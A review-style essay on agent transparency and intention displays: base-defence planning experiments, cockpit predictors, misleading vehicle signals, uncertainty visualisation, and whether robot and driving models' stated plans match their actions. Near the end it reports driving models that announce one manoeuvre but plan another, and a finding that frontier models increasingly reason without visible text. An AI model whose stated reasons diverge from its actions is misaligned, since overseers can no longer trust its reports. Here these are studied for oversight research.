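In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to defend a simulated base with two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a backup. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because the agent lacked information that the person had, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

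The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the reasons for it, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third made some wedges and vehicle icons see-through to mark uncertainty, and added sentences about uncertainties, such as the effect of fog on speed.

The rates in this table come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department. The figures for the first display were calculated from the increases reported in the review.

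| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would be right in five missions out of eight. With the plan alone, people did barely better, averaging about 5.5. They averaged 6.4 with the reasons and 6.9 with the third display. Response time and workload did not increase.

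Reasons improved both kinds of decision. The third display added only 2 percentage points to correct acceptances, which was not a significant difference, but it added a significant 14 points to correct rejections. This is the more valuable of the two gains, because a supervisor is there partly to catch bad plans. (Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so individual scores were coarse.)

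The third display represented the model's third level, but Bhaskara describes the added information as uncertainty and credits it with prompting people to question the agent, so those 14 points should not be credited to a forecast of outcomes. This fits how the agent went wrong. If a program lacks the information that the commander's priorities have changed, it can correctly forecast an arrival time and still recommend the wrong vehicle. A note about the missing information gives the supervisor a reason to check the latest messages.

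Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defence task and also added reasons and then uncertainty to the display. People made better decisions with the fuller displays and did not report a significant increase in workload, but they took longer to respond. Mercado and colleagues' finding of no delay may therefore not be typical.

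A 2016 experiment by Stowers and others tested projection separately from uncertainty. All three displays showed each plan and the reasons for it. The second added each plan's projected success on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with a sentence saying which vehicle should arrive first. The third also listed the agent's uncertainties and assumptions, for instance that it could not estimate how long a search would take and assumed a short one.

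People correctly accepted plans least often when the display gave only reasons, more often when it added projected success, and most often when it also showed uncertainty. They accepted and rejected plans significantly more accurately with the fullest display than with reasons alone. Projected success may have helped by itself, but the experiment did not establish this, because the fullest display also added uncertainty. People rated the display with projections but no uncertainty as the most usable and the fullest display as the least usable, even though they made their best decisions with the fullest one.

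### Projections on their own

The best evidence that projected outcomes improve understanding comes from an experiment by Selkowitz and others, which Bhaskara also reviews. Participants watched a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers and reacted to obstacles. The simulation paused at obstacles so that participants could answer questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and the likely results of its actions. An icon with one to three red blocks showed how much of a resource an action was expected to use.

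With this forecast, people answered questions about the robot's reasoning and about what would happen next significantly better than they did with reasons alone. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays. But the questions about results were largely about information the forecast already showed, so they partly tested whether people had read the icon. The participants could not redirect the robot, so better answers did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

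In one study where people had to act on a projection, it seems to have made them perform worse. Wright and others had participants guide a squad of soldiers and a robot along a route without wasting resources. One display used colours to show the resources each stretch would use, a second added reasons, and a third also added a bar graph of how each choice would affect the mission total. People used less fuel with the second and third displays than with the colours alone, but significantly more with the third than with the second. Battery use did not differ in the same way, and in an earlier version of the study without the robot, the displays made no difference to resource use. The harm is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that the graph helped, even though it forecast the resource use people were supposed to limit.

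Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on automated air traffic control by Bass and others. Colours and symbols showing uncertainty improved people's judgements, but adding the projected paths of aircraft did not significantly increase accuracy.

A forecast may help less here than it did in Vakil's cockpit, because pilots there needed to know whether the aircraft would miss a target, while a supervisor often needs to know whether the target is still the right one. A forecast can't show that the target is wrong if the commander has changed it and the agent doesn't know. This explanation fits the base-defence results, though none of these experiments tested it directly. A fair test would include some plans that were bad because the vehicle would arrive too late and others that were bad because the agent had the wrong goal.

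### Two drones in virtual reality

Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, tested what they called predictive interfaces on 24 people. Participants watched recordings of two drones looking for intruders and putting out simulated fires in a laboratory. They used either an ordinary screen with a map or a virtual-reality headset that let them move around inside the scene, each with or without predictive elements.

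These elements were based on neural networks' estimates of how relevant each drone was at that moment and how much danger it was in. The networks had been trained on an operator's ratings of earlier missions. The ordinary screen automatically selected the more relevant drone and displayed a warning sign if one was at risk. In virtual reality, a spotlight followed the more relevant drone, and smoke surrounded one in danger. Because these elements did not show where the drones would go, they are closer to a status display with automatic highlighting than to an intention display.

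The experimenters stopped the recording twice during each mission and asked about the drones' past, present and future positions and tasks. The table gives the average scores, with higher numbers meaning more workload in the first column and better awareness in the second.

| Interface | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 853 | 14.91 |
| Ordinary screen with predictions | 915 | 14.33 |
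| Virtual reality | 638 | 16.25 |
| Virtual reality with predictions | 740 | 16.46 |

Workload was 7 per cent higher with predictions than without them on the ordinary screen, and 16 per cent higher in virtual reality. Awareness with predictions was slightly lower on the screen and slightly higher in virtual reality. None of these differences was significant, nor was the variation across all four interfaces in workload (p = 0.11) or awareness (p = 0.23). Workload was significantly lower (p = 0.02) and awareness significantly higher (p = 0.04) in virtual reality than on the ordinary screen.

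The experiment was also better suited to testing the headset than the predictions. Each participant used one ordinary and one virtual-reality interface, but nobody used the same kind both with and without predictions. Testing the predictions therefore meant comparing different people, with only 12 users for each version. Roldán and colleagues put the statistical power of even their main comparison at 30 per cent, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the size they assumed about three times in ten.

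The researchers suspect that people needed training to interpret the cues. Some users of the predictive screen complained that it showed too much information or that its variables were hard to understand. The study is a reasonable warning against adding unexplained indicators, but it provides very little evidence about projected outcomes.

### How consistent are the results?

The most systematic comparison is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), which covers 17 experiments on transparent automation, about half of them military. In six, people responded to the automation's proposals, as in the base-defence task. More information generally helped these people accept good proposals and reject bad ones, and it did not raise their workload. People responded more slowly with more information in one study,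 faster in two and no differently in another.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report that no study in their sample found worse decision accuracy with more information, but Bhaskara describes a convoy experiment by Wright and others that did. People accepted fewer bad suggestions to change route when the display gave reasons for the suggestions. The improvement disappeared when the display also gave the age of the report behind the suggestion, apparently because people were unsure how to interpret the age.

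All 17 experiments added information cumulatively, so a display with projections also had everything from the simpler versions. None could therefore measure the value of projections shown without reasons, which Chen and colleagues had suggested for urgent decisions. In one reviewed study that bears more closely on projection, drones that displayed their past, present or projected flight paths improved people's awareness. In another, a robot announced its movements and what it saw, and adding the expected result, such as avoiding a collision, did not improve awareness further.

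Twelve of the experiments used non-experts, typically students or local residents. Real supervisors would know their vehicles better, and might already be able to estimate an arrival time. Experts can still benefit from a more transparent system. When a collision-avoidance system showed 34 ship's navigators more about its decisions and planned actions, they understood traffic situations better and their workload did not increase.

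Recent work has also moved towards telling supervisors what to do. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which inform a decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the user towards a particular choice. The agent in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) is prescriptive because it recommends the operator's next action. Operators usually followed its advice and strongly preferred having it.

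Participants believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. The difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.039), which counts only an increase as evidence, but would not be on the more usual two-sided test. Both figures are participants' estimates of their own ability, not counts of drones they managed well. High acceptance of recommendations is a good result only if the recommendations are good, and in the base-defence task three in every eight recommended plans were bad.

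## What happens when the forecast is wrong, uncertain or ignored?

People often act on a wrong forecast the first time they see one, and may then rely less on good forecasts for a while. The harm from an error depends partly on its cause. Some errors are visible on the screen long before they matter, while others stay hidden until the machine does something unexpected.

### How each kind of error looks

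NASA's green line restarts from the aircraft's real position at every update, so a pilot can sometimes tell what is wrong from how the line moves.

| Cause of the error | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| The wind or some other condition differs from the computer's data | The far end of the line creeps in one direction |
| Someone changes a setting | The line jumps at that moment |
| The automation revises its plan | The line jumps although nobody touched anything |
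| The model contains a wrong rule | The line looks steady until the machine fails to follow it |
| The viewer takes a plan for a forecast | The line stays where it was while the machine moves away from it |

If the wind forecast is wrong by a steady 10 knots, the predicted altitude is off by about 275 feet five minutes ahead but only 55 feet one minute ahead. A crew watching the predicted altitude at a waypoint would therefore see it change gradually by 220 feet over four minutes, and could tell from the change that the forecast is wrong and in which direction.

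A wrong rule gives no such clue. Every new run of the simulation repeats the mistake, so the line doesn't move. This is probably the most dangerous of the five errors, because a steady line looks trustworthy.

When a pilot lowers the flaps and the predicted line jumps, the old line was right for the old settings. The pilot who moved the lever knows why it jumped, but a colleague who was looking elsewhere may not. A revised plan is harder for everyone to handle because people may already have acted on the earlier one, such as a worker who stepped into a space that a robot's first plan left free. Leaving the old line faintly visible for a few seconds would at least show that something had changed.

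The last case can occur even when the computer makes no error. For example, the corridor robot's arrow correctly showed the robot's goal even while the robot was backing away from someone.

### Predicting the other aircraft

A pilot avoiding traffic has to predict what an aircraft that somebody else controls will do. Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, tested how much a drawn prediction helps. The pilots were flight instructors with an average of 341 flight hours. The abstract gives their number as eighteen, but the method section lists fifteen, which matches the statistics.

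Each pilot flew sixty flights of a minute or two on a desktop simulator, steering towards a waypoint with one other aircraft nearby. In nine flights out of ten, the other aircraft was on course to enter a protected zone around the pilot's own, which extended 3 miles to each side and 1,500 feet above and below. Pilots could turn, climb, descend or change speed to prevent this, but had to stay as close as possible to their assigned course.

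The simplest of the three displays drew a line showing where the pilot's own aircraft would be over the next 45 seconds. The second added a similar line for the other aircraft. The third also drew a "threat vector", a short line pointing towards the other aircraft from the place where the two would pass closest. Its length equalled the radius of the protected zone, so if its tip touched the other aircraft's line, the two were going to come too close.

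Each addition reduced the number of predicted conflicts, moments when the two aircraft would come too close if both held their course (p < 0.01). Actual conflicts and overall workload also fell, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09 and p = 0.08). The abstract presents all three results as improvements without qualification. The measure of predicted conflicts also somewhat favors the threat vector, because that display showed pilots those conflicts directly.

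The workload ratings are more convincing on mental demand, which fell clearly as the displays worked out more of the geometry. Adding the other aircraft's line produced the larger drop. Pilots with the threat vector turned more and flew longer paths than those with only the two lines, which may have offset some of the effort the vector saved.

Wickens and Morphew worried that extra symbols would clutter the screen and keep pilots' eyes on it. As a stand-in for looking out of the window, they had the pilots watch for faint marks along the top of the display. Pilots caught about 70 per cent of the marks and took about 4.1 seconds to respond, whichever display they had. The predictions therefore had no measurable effect on how much attention pilots had left for looking outside.

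The other aircraft never changed its heading or speed in response to the pilot, and pilots were told this in the instructions. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct prediction helps someone who knows it is correct. Real traffic turns, levels off and starts to descend. If an aircraft leaves level flight at 2,000 feet per minute just after the computer draws its predicted path, it will be off by 1,500 feet, the entire vertical margin, within 45 seconds.

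### The first false signal

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues gave 60 people a false forecast without warning. The participants walked across a life-size virtual street in front of an automated car with a pulsing light band. A consent form had told them that a lit band meant the car was giving way. Over 36 crossings, the band lit up 18 times, and the car stopped every time.

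On the 37th crossing, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, and the car kept going at 30 miles per hour. It would have reached the pedestrian in 2.8 seconds. Thirty-five per cent of the participants walked onto the road.

For half of the participants, the band had normally lit up one second before the car began to brake, so it was a forecast. For the rest, it had lit up one second after braking began, so it showed what the car was already doing. People crossed earlier when they had the forecast, but the two groups were about equally likely to be misled by the false signal. It seems that people can also rely too heavily on a status display once it has been right often enough.

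A third is a high proportion, but two thirds of the participants held back. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* also reports that people considered the car's movement along with its signal when the signal malfunctioned. Designers can't count on this, because the earlier a signal comes, the less movement pedestrians have to check it against. A car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't until it starts braking.

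In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) had people guess which of six coloured squares a robot arm was about to reach for. A screen on the robot showed a pair of eyes looking at the target, arrows pointing to it, or nothing. People chose a square on a tablet and then used the remaining time for a memory task, so a quicker guess left more time for that task. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 42 people each time.

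The eyes or arrows indicated the correct square for 18 movements, then the wrong square for two. Before these errors, people with the eyes chose the right square sooner than people with no cue. In the six movements after the errors, this advantage was no longer significant in either run, and people with arrows had also slowed down. Trust in the eyes, on a five-point scale, fell from 3.75 to 2.36 in the first run and from 3.82 to 2.54 in the second. Trust stayed roughly level among people who had no cue and so saw no error.

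Speed and trust then largely recovered over another twelve correct movements. In the first run, trust in the eyes returned to 3.39, not significantly below its level before the errors. The evidence that the speed advantage returned is weaker, because the overall difference among the three groups fell just short of significance in both runs.

Slowing down may have been reasonable, since people who had stopped believing the eyes could wait for the arm to show where it was going, which added less than a second. The analysis compares movements before and after the errors, so it measures lost confidence rather than how many people followed the wrong cue. The slow period might matter more for a supervisor than it did here, because a correct warning could arrive during it.

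A cue can also fail because people don't use it. In their earlier experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did not explicitly tell participants that the eyes and arrows predicted the arm's movement. Many said they had not used them, and many missed the deliberate mismatches. The eyes still drew people's gaze to the right square sooner, but people did not name the target faster. In the new experiment, the researchers explained the cues, exaggerated the difference between near and far targets, and gave a demonstration first. Instruction may not be enough when people are busy, since some airline pilots forgot about the green line under pressure.

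### Watching the line and missing the rest

A correct forecast can still do harm if it holds people's attention. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 26 simulator studies in which something rare happened without warning, such as an aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 32 per cent of the events counted, although all of them were clearly visible to a pilot who looked in the right place.

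Ten of the studies tested a tunnel drawn along the path ahead. With the tunnel, pilots missed 45 per cent of events outside the window, compared with 22 per cent without it. When the event was the first surprise of the experiment, the figures were 55 and 33 per cent. Hooey and colleagues suspect that the tunnel kept pilots' eyes inside the cockpit and also held their attention once they were looking at it.

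Adding a picture of the route to the cockpit did little to help pilots catch faulty clearances from air traffic control. They missed 64 per cent with the picture and 65 per cent without it. The picture may have helped when the clearance was possible but unwise, such as a turn onto an occupied taxiway. Pilots missed 75 per cent of those with the picture and 86 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

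These comparisons are across different experiments, so some of the gaps may come from differences in the pilots or the scenarios. Many of the studies also tested pilots flying alone, and a second pilot might have been looking out of the window.

In Iani and Wickens's *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation*, forty pilots flew curved approaches, half with a tunnel display and half with the same guidance as written headings and altitudes. On the third approach, a storm on the navigation map changed direction. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the tunnel group said they had noticed the change, compared with 20 per cent of the others, which is the opposite of what the tunnel's critics would expect.

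The likely reason is that the tunnel made the flying much easier. Pilots strayed an average of 15 metres from their path with it and 203 metres with the written instructions, so the tunnel group had more attention to spare. The map was also in the corner of the same screen, whereas every event in the tunnel studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled was outside the window. Most of those events were also stranger than a weather change. A predicted path may well help pilots notice things near it but make them worse at noticing things elsewhere.

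Noticing the storm did not clearly lead to better choices. Pilots chose between a short route close to the storm and a longer one around it, and the two groups chose the short route at similar rates. A radio call about the storm made more difference than the display did.

### How many warnings are true?

A display that highlights trouble on the predicted path invites people to trust each highlight. Suppose 5 per cent of descents will miss an altitude constraint, and the forecast flags 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the descents that would have been fine. Over 200 descents, a pilot would see 28 flags on average, of which 9 would be correct and 19 would be false alarms.

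| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would miss the constraint | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would meet it | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Only 9 of the 28 warnings, or about 32 per cent, are true, although the forecast is correct for nine descents in ten. Far more descents would meet the constraint than miss it, so false warnings about a small share of them outnumber the true warnings. If only 1 per cent of descents would miss the constraint, about 8 per cent of the warnings would be true.

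The absence of a warning, on the other hand, is very reliable, since 171 of the 172 descents without one turn out fine. A pilot who learns this will reasonably stop checking, and will then be unprepared for the one descent in 200 that goes wrong without a warning.

A designer can change these numbers by changing the alerting system's sensitivity or its threshold, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* treats separately. With a higher threshold, the system warns only when the predicted miss is large. If the forecast then flagged 70 per cent of the bad descents and 2 per cent of the good ones, about 65 per cent of its warnings would be true, but in every 200 descents it would fail to flag three bad ones instead of one.

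One way to tell good and bad descents apart more accurately is to wait, because a forecast improves as the aircraft approaches the constraint. If waiting two minutes still let the display catch 90 per cent of bad descents and cut false warnings to 2 per cent of good ones, about 70 per cent of warnings would be true, but the crew would have two minutes less to act on them.

Pilots may also find it hard to learn how good the warnings are. A crew that extends the air brakes after a warning will usually meet the constraint, but can't tell whether it would have met it without them. The crew can find out only by ignoring a warning, and about two times in three nothing bad happens. Crews would learn from this to ignore warnings, including the correct ones.

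A 32 per cent warning is still useful. The chance of a miss was one in twenty before the warning and is nearly one in three after it, which justifies checking the altitude and speed but not extending the brakes without looking. A display could encourage that check by showing "check altitude at CAMRN" rather than "too high".

### Four ways to show doubt

A predicted path drawn as a single thin line looks equally certain along its whole length. To show uncertainty, designers can widen the line into a band, draw several possible paths, end the line earlier, or state a probability.

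If errors in the wind forecast had a standard deviation of 10 knots and were the only source of uncertainty, a band meant to contain the aircraft 95 per cent of the time would extend about 110 feet above and below the forecast line one minute ahead, and about 540 feet five minutes ahead. The widening band shows at a glance that the forecast is less accurate further ahead. But people may read its edge as a limit, even though one aircraft in twenty will cross it.

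The band also need not be symmetrical. A jet with its engines at idle can't easily descend more steeply than planned, but many things can make it descend less steeply, so there may be more uncertainty above the planned path than below it. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) describes a tube that can be wider on one side of a predicted path than on the other. The method removes uncertainty along the path, so the tube shows where something might go but not how early or late it might get there. Timing could matter more than position to a pedestrian or a robot's co-worker.

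Separate lines work well when a forecast depends on a choice. If an aircraft will either level off at 10,000 feet or continue to 8,000, a band covering both would be centred on 9,000, where the aircraft will not level off. Two labelled lines avoid this problem, although ten would be hard to tell apart.

A computer can produce both the lines and a probability by repeating the fast-time simulation with slightly different winds and weights. If 32 runs in 100 miss the constraint, it can display "32 per cent". The number is compact, but it needs a label identifying the event it refers to, and it doesn't show what would reduce the risk.

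Shortening the line removes its least reliable part and reduces clutter, but it can leave out the waypoint, as the five-minute line did on the way to CAMRN. The viewer also can't tell whether the line ends because the computer can't predict what comes next or because nothing is going to change.

All of these methods show only the uncertainties that the programmer included in the model. A band calculated from wind errors will be narrow even if the simulation has the wrong rule for levelling off, and no band covers the pilot's decision to lower the flaps. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) addresses a similar problem by combining the statistical interval around a forecast with a separate rating of how much confidence it deserves. In its experiments, non-experts made decisions about a hazard, with money at stake.

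In the third experiment, the researchers blurred the interval itself to show low confidence, but they had trouble finding a design that conveyed doubt without changing the interval's apparent shape or position. This problem would be worse for a predicted flight path, because a pilot needs to see exactly where it crosses a ridge or an altitude limit. A sharp line with a written label beside it may be less elegant but safer.

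### Do people use the doubt correctly?

In 1998 Andre and Cutler complained in *Displaying Uncertainty in Advanced Navigation Systems* that few human factors studies had looked at how to display uncertainty to users. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) says that such experiments are still scarce for maps. It says that showing uncertainty may make a map more credible because it discloses the map's limits, or less credible if readers think it means the map is unreliable. In one study it reviews, people used maps of predicted hazards to choose where to live, and those more inclined to take risks interpreted the uncertainty differently from cautious people.

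Results from automated cars are just as mixed. Colley and colleagues cite a study in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised trust and situation awareness. The drivers who saw uncertainty bars took control sooner but trusted the car less. Lower trust is the right response if the car is about to fail, so neither trust rating shows whether people used the information well.

Better evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. In the base-defence experiment, notes about uncertainty helped people reject bad plans. In the remote-control experiment by Cardinaels and others, predictions helped only when the display also showed how uncertain the path was. But the convoy drivers who learned how old a report was seem not to have known how to use that information. The successful displays may have worked because they showed people something they could check or allow for.

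An experimenter could test whether people use a stated probability correctly by showing the same predicted path with "10 per cent", "30 per cent" and "80 per cent" beside it and recording who intervenes. People who use the number well should intervene more often as it rises, and should require a higher number when intervening has serious drawbacks. If people intervene at the same rate at all three probabilities, they are ignoring the number, even if they say they like having it.

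### What a fair test must contain

To show whether an intention display can do harm, a fair experiment has to include wrong forecasts, preferably of more than one kind, since a predicted line that slowly shifts and one that stays steady but wrong call for different skills. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew tested predictors that were sometimes wrong in a follow-up to the traffic experiment. The scoring should count needless interventions as well as missed ones, or a display that makes people intervene too readily will look like a success.

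The control group should have the same information without the prediction. For the descent to CAMRN, its display would show the current and next modes, the wind, the recent path, and the required descent of 8,000 feet in 27 miles, or 296 feet per mile. Any remaining advantage would then come from the forecast rather than the extra data. Iani and Wickens did this for the tunnel by presenting the same guidance as text.

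A test should also keep the operator busy with something that matters, and the main task has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. When Musicant and colleagues tested their remote-driving display with a delay of 150 milliseconds, people had three crashes with the display and three without it. They coped with that delay well enough unaided, so the result is little evidence about longer delays.

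| Experiment | Wrong predictions or signals | Control with equal information | Competing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Morphew | None | No | Yes |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues | 2 of 50 trials | No | No |
| Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch | 2 of 38 trials | No | Yes |
| Iani and Wickens | None | Yes | Yes |

Time is the hardest requirement to meet. The pedestrians and the people watching the robot arm each saw 18 correct signals before the first false one, in sessions of an hour or less. That was enough for a third of the pedestrians to walk in front of a car, but a commuter might see thousands of correct signals before a false one. A pilot with the warning system in the example would meet one unflagged miss every 200 descents on average. People may also study a new line closely for an afternoon but stop looking at it after a month.

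Surprise is also hard to study, because each person can be truly surprised only once. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 48 per cent of first events and 29 per cent of later ones, so repeat trials on the same pilots don't measure how they respond to a true surprise. An experimenter would need roughly 80 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 55 against 33 per cent, whereas Vakil had eight in all. It would be cheaper to put the display into a training simulator that airline crews already visit, let them use it over several visits, and arrange one wrong forecast for each crew near the end.

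## Can a system that learned its behaviour announce its next step?

A learned system can often show what it will do in the next second or so fairly accurately, at least in familiar surroundings, but its announcements about a longer task are much less reliable. An autopilot is easier to forecast because engineers wrote its rules, so a program can apply the same rules in advance. A learned system instead uses a neural network, called a policy, that takes in camera images and other measurements and puts out actions. Training on examples sets the numbers in the network, and no line of code specifies when anything will happen. The policy may produce each action as it is needed, without storing a plan that a display could show.

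A designer can still run the policy in a simulated world, train it to output a path or pictures before it acts, or have it state its plan in words.

### Running the policy ahead of the robot

A learned controller is easier to copy than an autopilot. Vakil had to guess some of the autopilot's rules, whereas anyone who has a network's file can copy it exactly without understanding it. Simulating the controller's surroundings is harder, because the copy needs camera images of events that haven't happened yet. *iMaC* (2026) points out that the robot arm's commands and geometry largely determine where it will be, so the arm is easier to predict in these images than how everything else will respond.

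Many policies also choose their actions partly at random. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a robot policy that writes a short plan and then moves. On tasks it had been trained for, the written plan was always right, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the plan might be to pick up the soup, but the arm would grasp the cream cheese.

Suppose the arm takes the soup in 70 per cent of runs and the cream cheese in 30 (invented figures). If a display shows one simulated run and the real robot then does a fresh run, the two will match only 58 per cent of the time, even with a perfect simulator. Wu and colleagues avoid this by simulating several action sequences, using another model to select the one whose outcome fits the written plan, and carrying out that same sequence. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks. However, their predictions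 came from parallel copies of the simulated test environment, which are not available for a real kitchen.

### Robots that predict their own video

A learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change, can replace the simulator, and some robot policies now have one built in. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, an NVIDIA system that generates a short video of what the robot's cameras will see next, along with the matching actions. The real robots followed the video closely even when it showed the wrong action, and most failures came from errors in the video. On ten tasks missing from its training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, a two-armed robot made only 39.5 per cent of the possible progress, so wrong videos were probably common.

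This is useful for an intention display, because somebody watching the video could see a mistake before the robot made it. They would have to be quick, though, because each batch of actions on the two-armed robot lasts 1.6 seconds. People who checked a robot's planned motions in a headset took about 12 seconds for each one. Ye and colleagues also give examples of the match but don't report how often it occurs.

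*GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a policy's predictions matched what happened next. The policy predicts video and actions together, and the researchers ran it on 50 simulated tasks, comparing the predicted camera frames with the frames that followed. In scenes like those it had trained on, the predictions were accurate enough to show failures in advance. The researchers reviewed 20 of these failures, drawn at random, and in 19 the predicted frames showed the outcome correctly, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order. The policy went ahead anyway, presumably because nothing checked the predicted frames against the instruction, as a person might have.

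The predictions were less reliable when the researchers changed the background, clutter, lighting and table height. Of 20 failures in these scenes, 13 came from how the policy interpreted the scene. In some, events differed from the prediction, while in others the gripper took the wrong object, as the predicted frames had shown. The success rate was 85 per cent in the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27 per cent in those with the least accurate, which made up a third of the episodes.

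The preview is therefore least accurate in unfamiliar surroundings, where a supervisor needs it most. But inaccurate predictions can themselves serve as a warning. In the changed scenes, episodes were twice as likely to succeed if the predictions for the first 100 steps were accurate. A display could show how far each predicted frame was from what the camera then recorded, much as a plant operator could watch the correction to a controller's forecast grow.

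Predicting further ahead is difficult because the model builds on frames it has already predicted, and Sidorov and colleagues note that its errors accumulate. The robot also may not carry out the later steps. The system in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) predicts four steps of compressed video, acts on the first, discards the rest and predicts again. Most of what a display could show is therefore provisional, as it is with a plant controller that recalculates its moves every minute.

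Making these systems faster can also degrade the picture. DreamZero at first took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. Its designers cut this to 0.15 seconds, partly by training the network to settle on its actions while the video is still partly noise. *AdaPolicy* (2026) mentions two other systems, UVA and UWM, that learn from video but don't generate it when the robot runs. A supervisor then has no picture to look at, though the robot may still benefit from having learned to predict.

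### Does the announcement drive the action?

If a robot announces that it will pick up the soup and then fumbles the tin, the announcement guided the arm and matched what the robot was trying to do, but the attempt failed. If the arm would have reached for the cream cheese regardless of the announcement, the announcement never described what drives the action. One run may not show which of these happened. An announcement that has no effect on the arm can even be right for months, as long as the situations are ordinary.

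A researcher can test whether an announcement influences the action by changing the announcement and seeing whether the action changes too. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) does this for robots in which one network plans waypoints, such as an arm position to reach, and a second generates the movements between them. A waypoint can look sensible and still have almost no effect on the movement. The test compares how much the movement changes when researchers shift the waypoint with how much it changes when the second network draws new random numbers. Suppose random variation alone moves the hand's path by 2 centimetres. If shifting the waypoint by 10 centimetres moves the path by 9, the waypoint is influencing the movement. If the path moves by only 2, the shift has made no more difference than random variation, and displaying the waypoint would be of little use.

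*MolmoAct* (2025) describes a robot policy that users can steer by drawing a path of up to four straight segments on the camera image. The policy takes the marked image as input and follows the sketch. Users can test whether the path affects the arm's motion by redrawing it and watching the arm.

A language model's written reasoning can also steer its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models move through simple grid worlds. When the researchers gave a model the opening of its reasoning from a different decision and then forced it to choose, its action followed the transplanted reasoning. This is good evidence that the text influenced the action, at least in a small artificial world, but it doesn't show that the text contained everything that mattered. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026),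 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text for a display to draw on.

### Cars that explain and then do something else

For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a driving model that writes a short text before it plans a path. The text describes the scene, gives a reason for the next move and names a manoeuvre, such as yielding or keeping its lane. The researchers used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether the text and the path agreed in about 20,000 German driving scenes.

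| How the model was trained | Path fits the named manoeuvre | Path fits the stated reason | Everything agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| On example drives only | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Also rewarded for accurate paths | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Also rewarded for accuracy and consistency | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

Even the most consistent version planned a path that contradicted its named manoeuvre about one time in six, so a driver who read "yielding" on the windscreen would have reason to be ready to brake. Part of the improvement in the last row may come from the scoring, because the reward came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's judgements and Gemini then marked the results. However, Gemini's judgements agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples.

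The researchers then painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, a version trained for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5, a published driving model, wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing. The consistent version recognised the hazard and planned a matching response in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. That is about five scenes against three, which the paper presents as a 1.6-fold improvement. The cars in these tests never drove the planned paths, so the figures measure only whether the model's statements matched its plans.

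Foutter and colleagues say that agreement between a model's stated reasons and its path doesn't prove that the reasons produced the path. The model could work out the path in some other way and still give a matching reason. Their stricter test is to change the reason or the scene and see whether the path changes. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, it should go straight on when the tree is gone.

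### What will the next tap do?

A software agent built on a language model chooses an action, such as a tap or a typed command, sees the result, and chooses again. Its exact next action is easy to show because the model has to output the command before it is carried out. A phone could highlight the button the agent is about to press. The agent's explanation of that action is less reliable.

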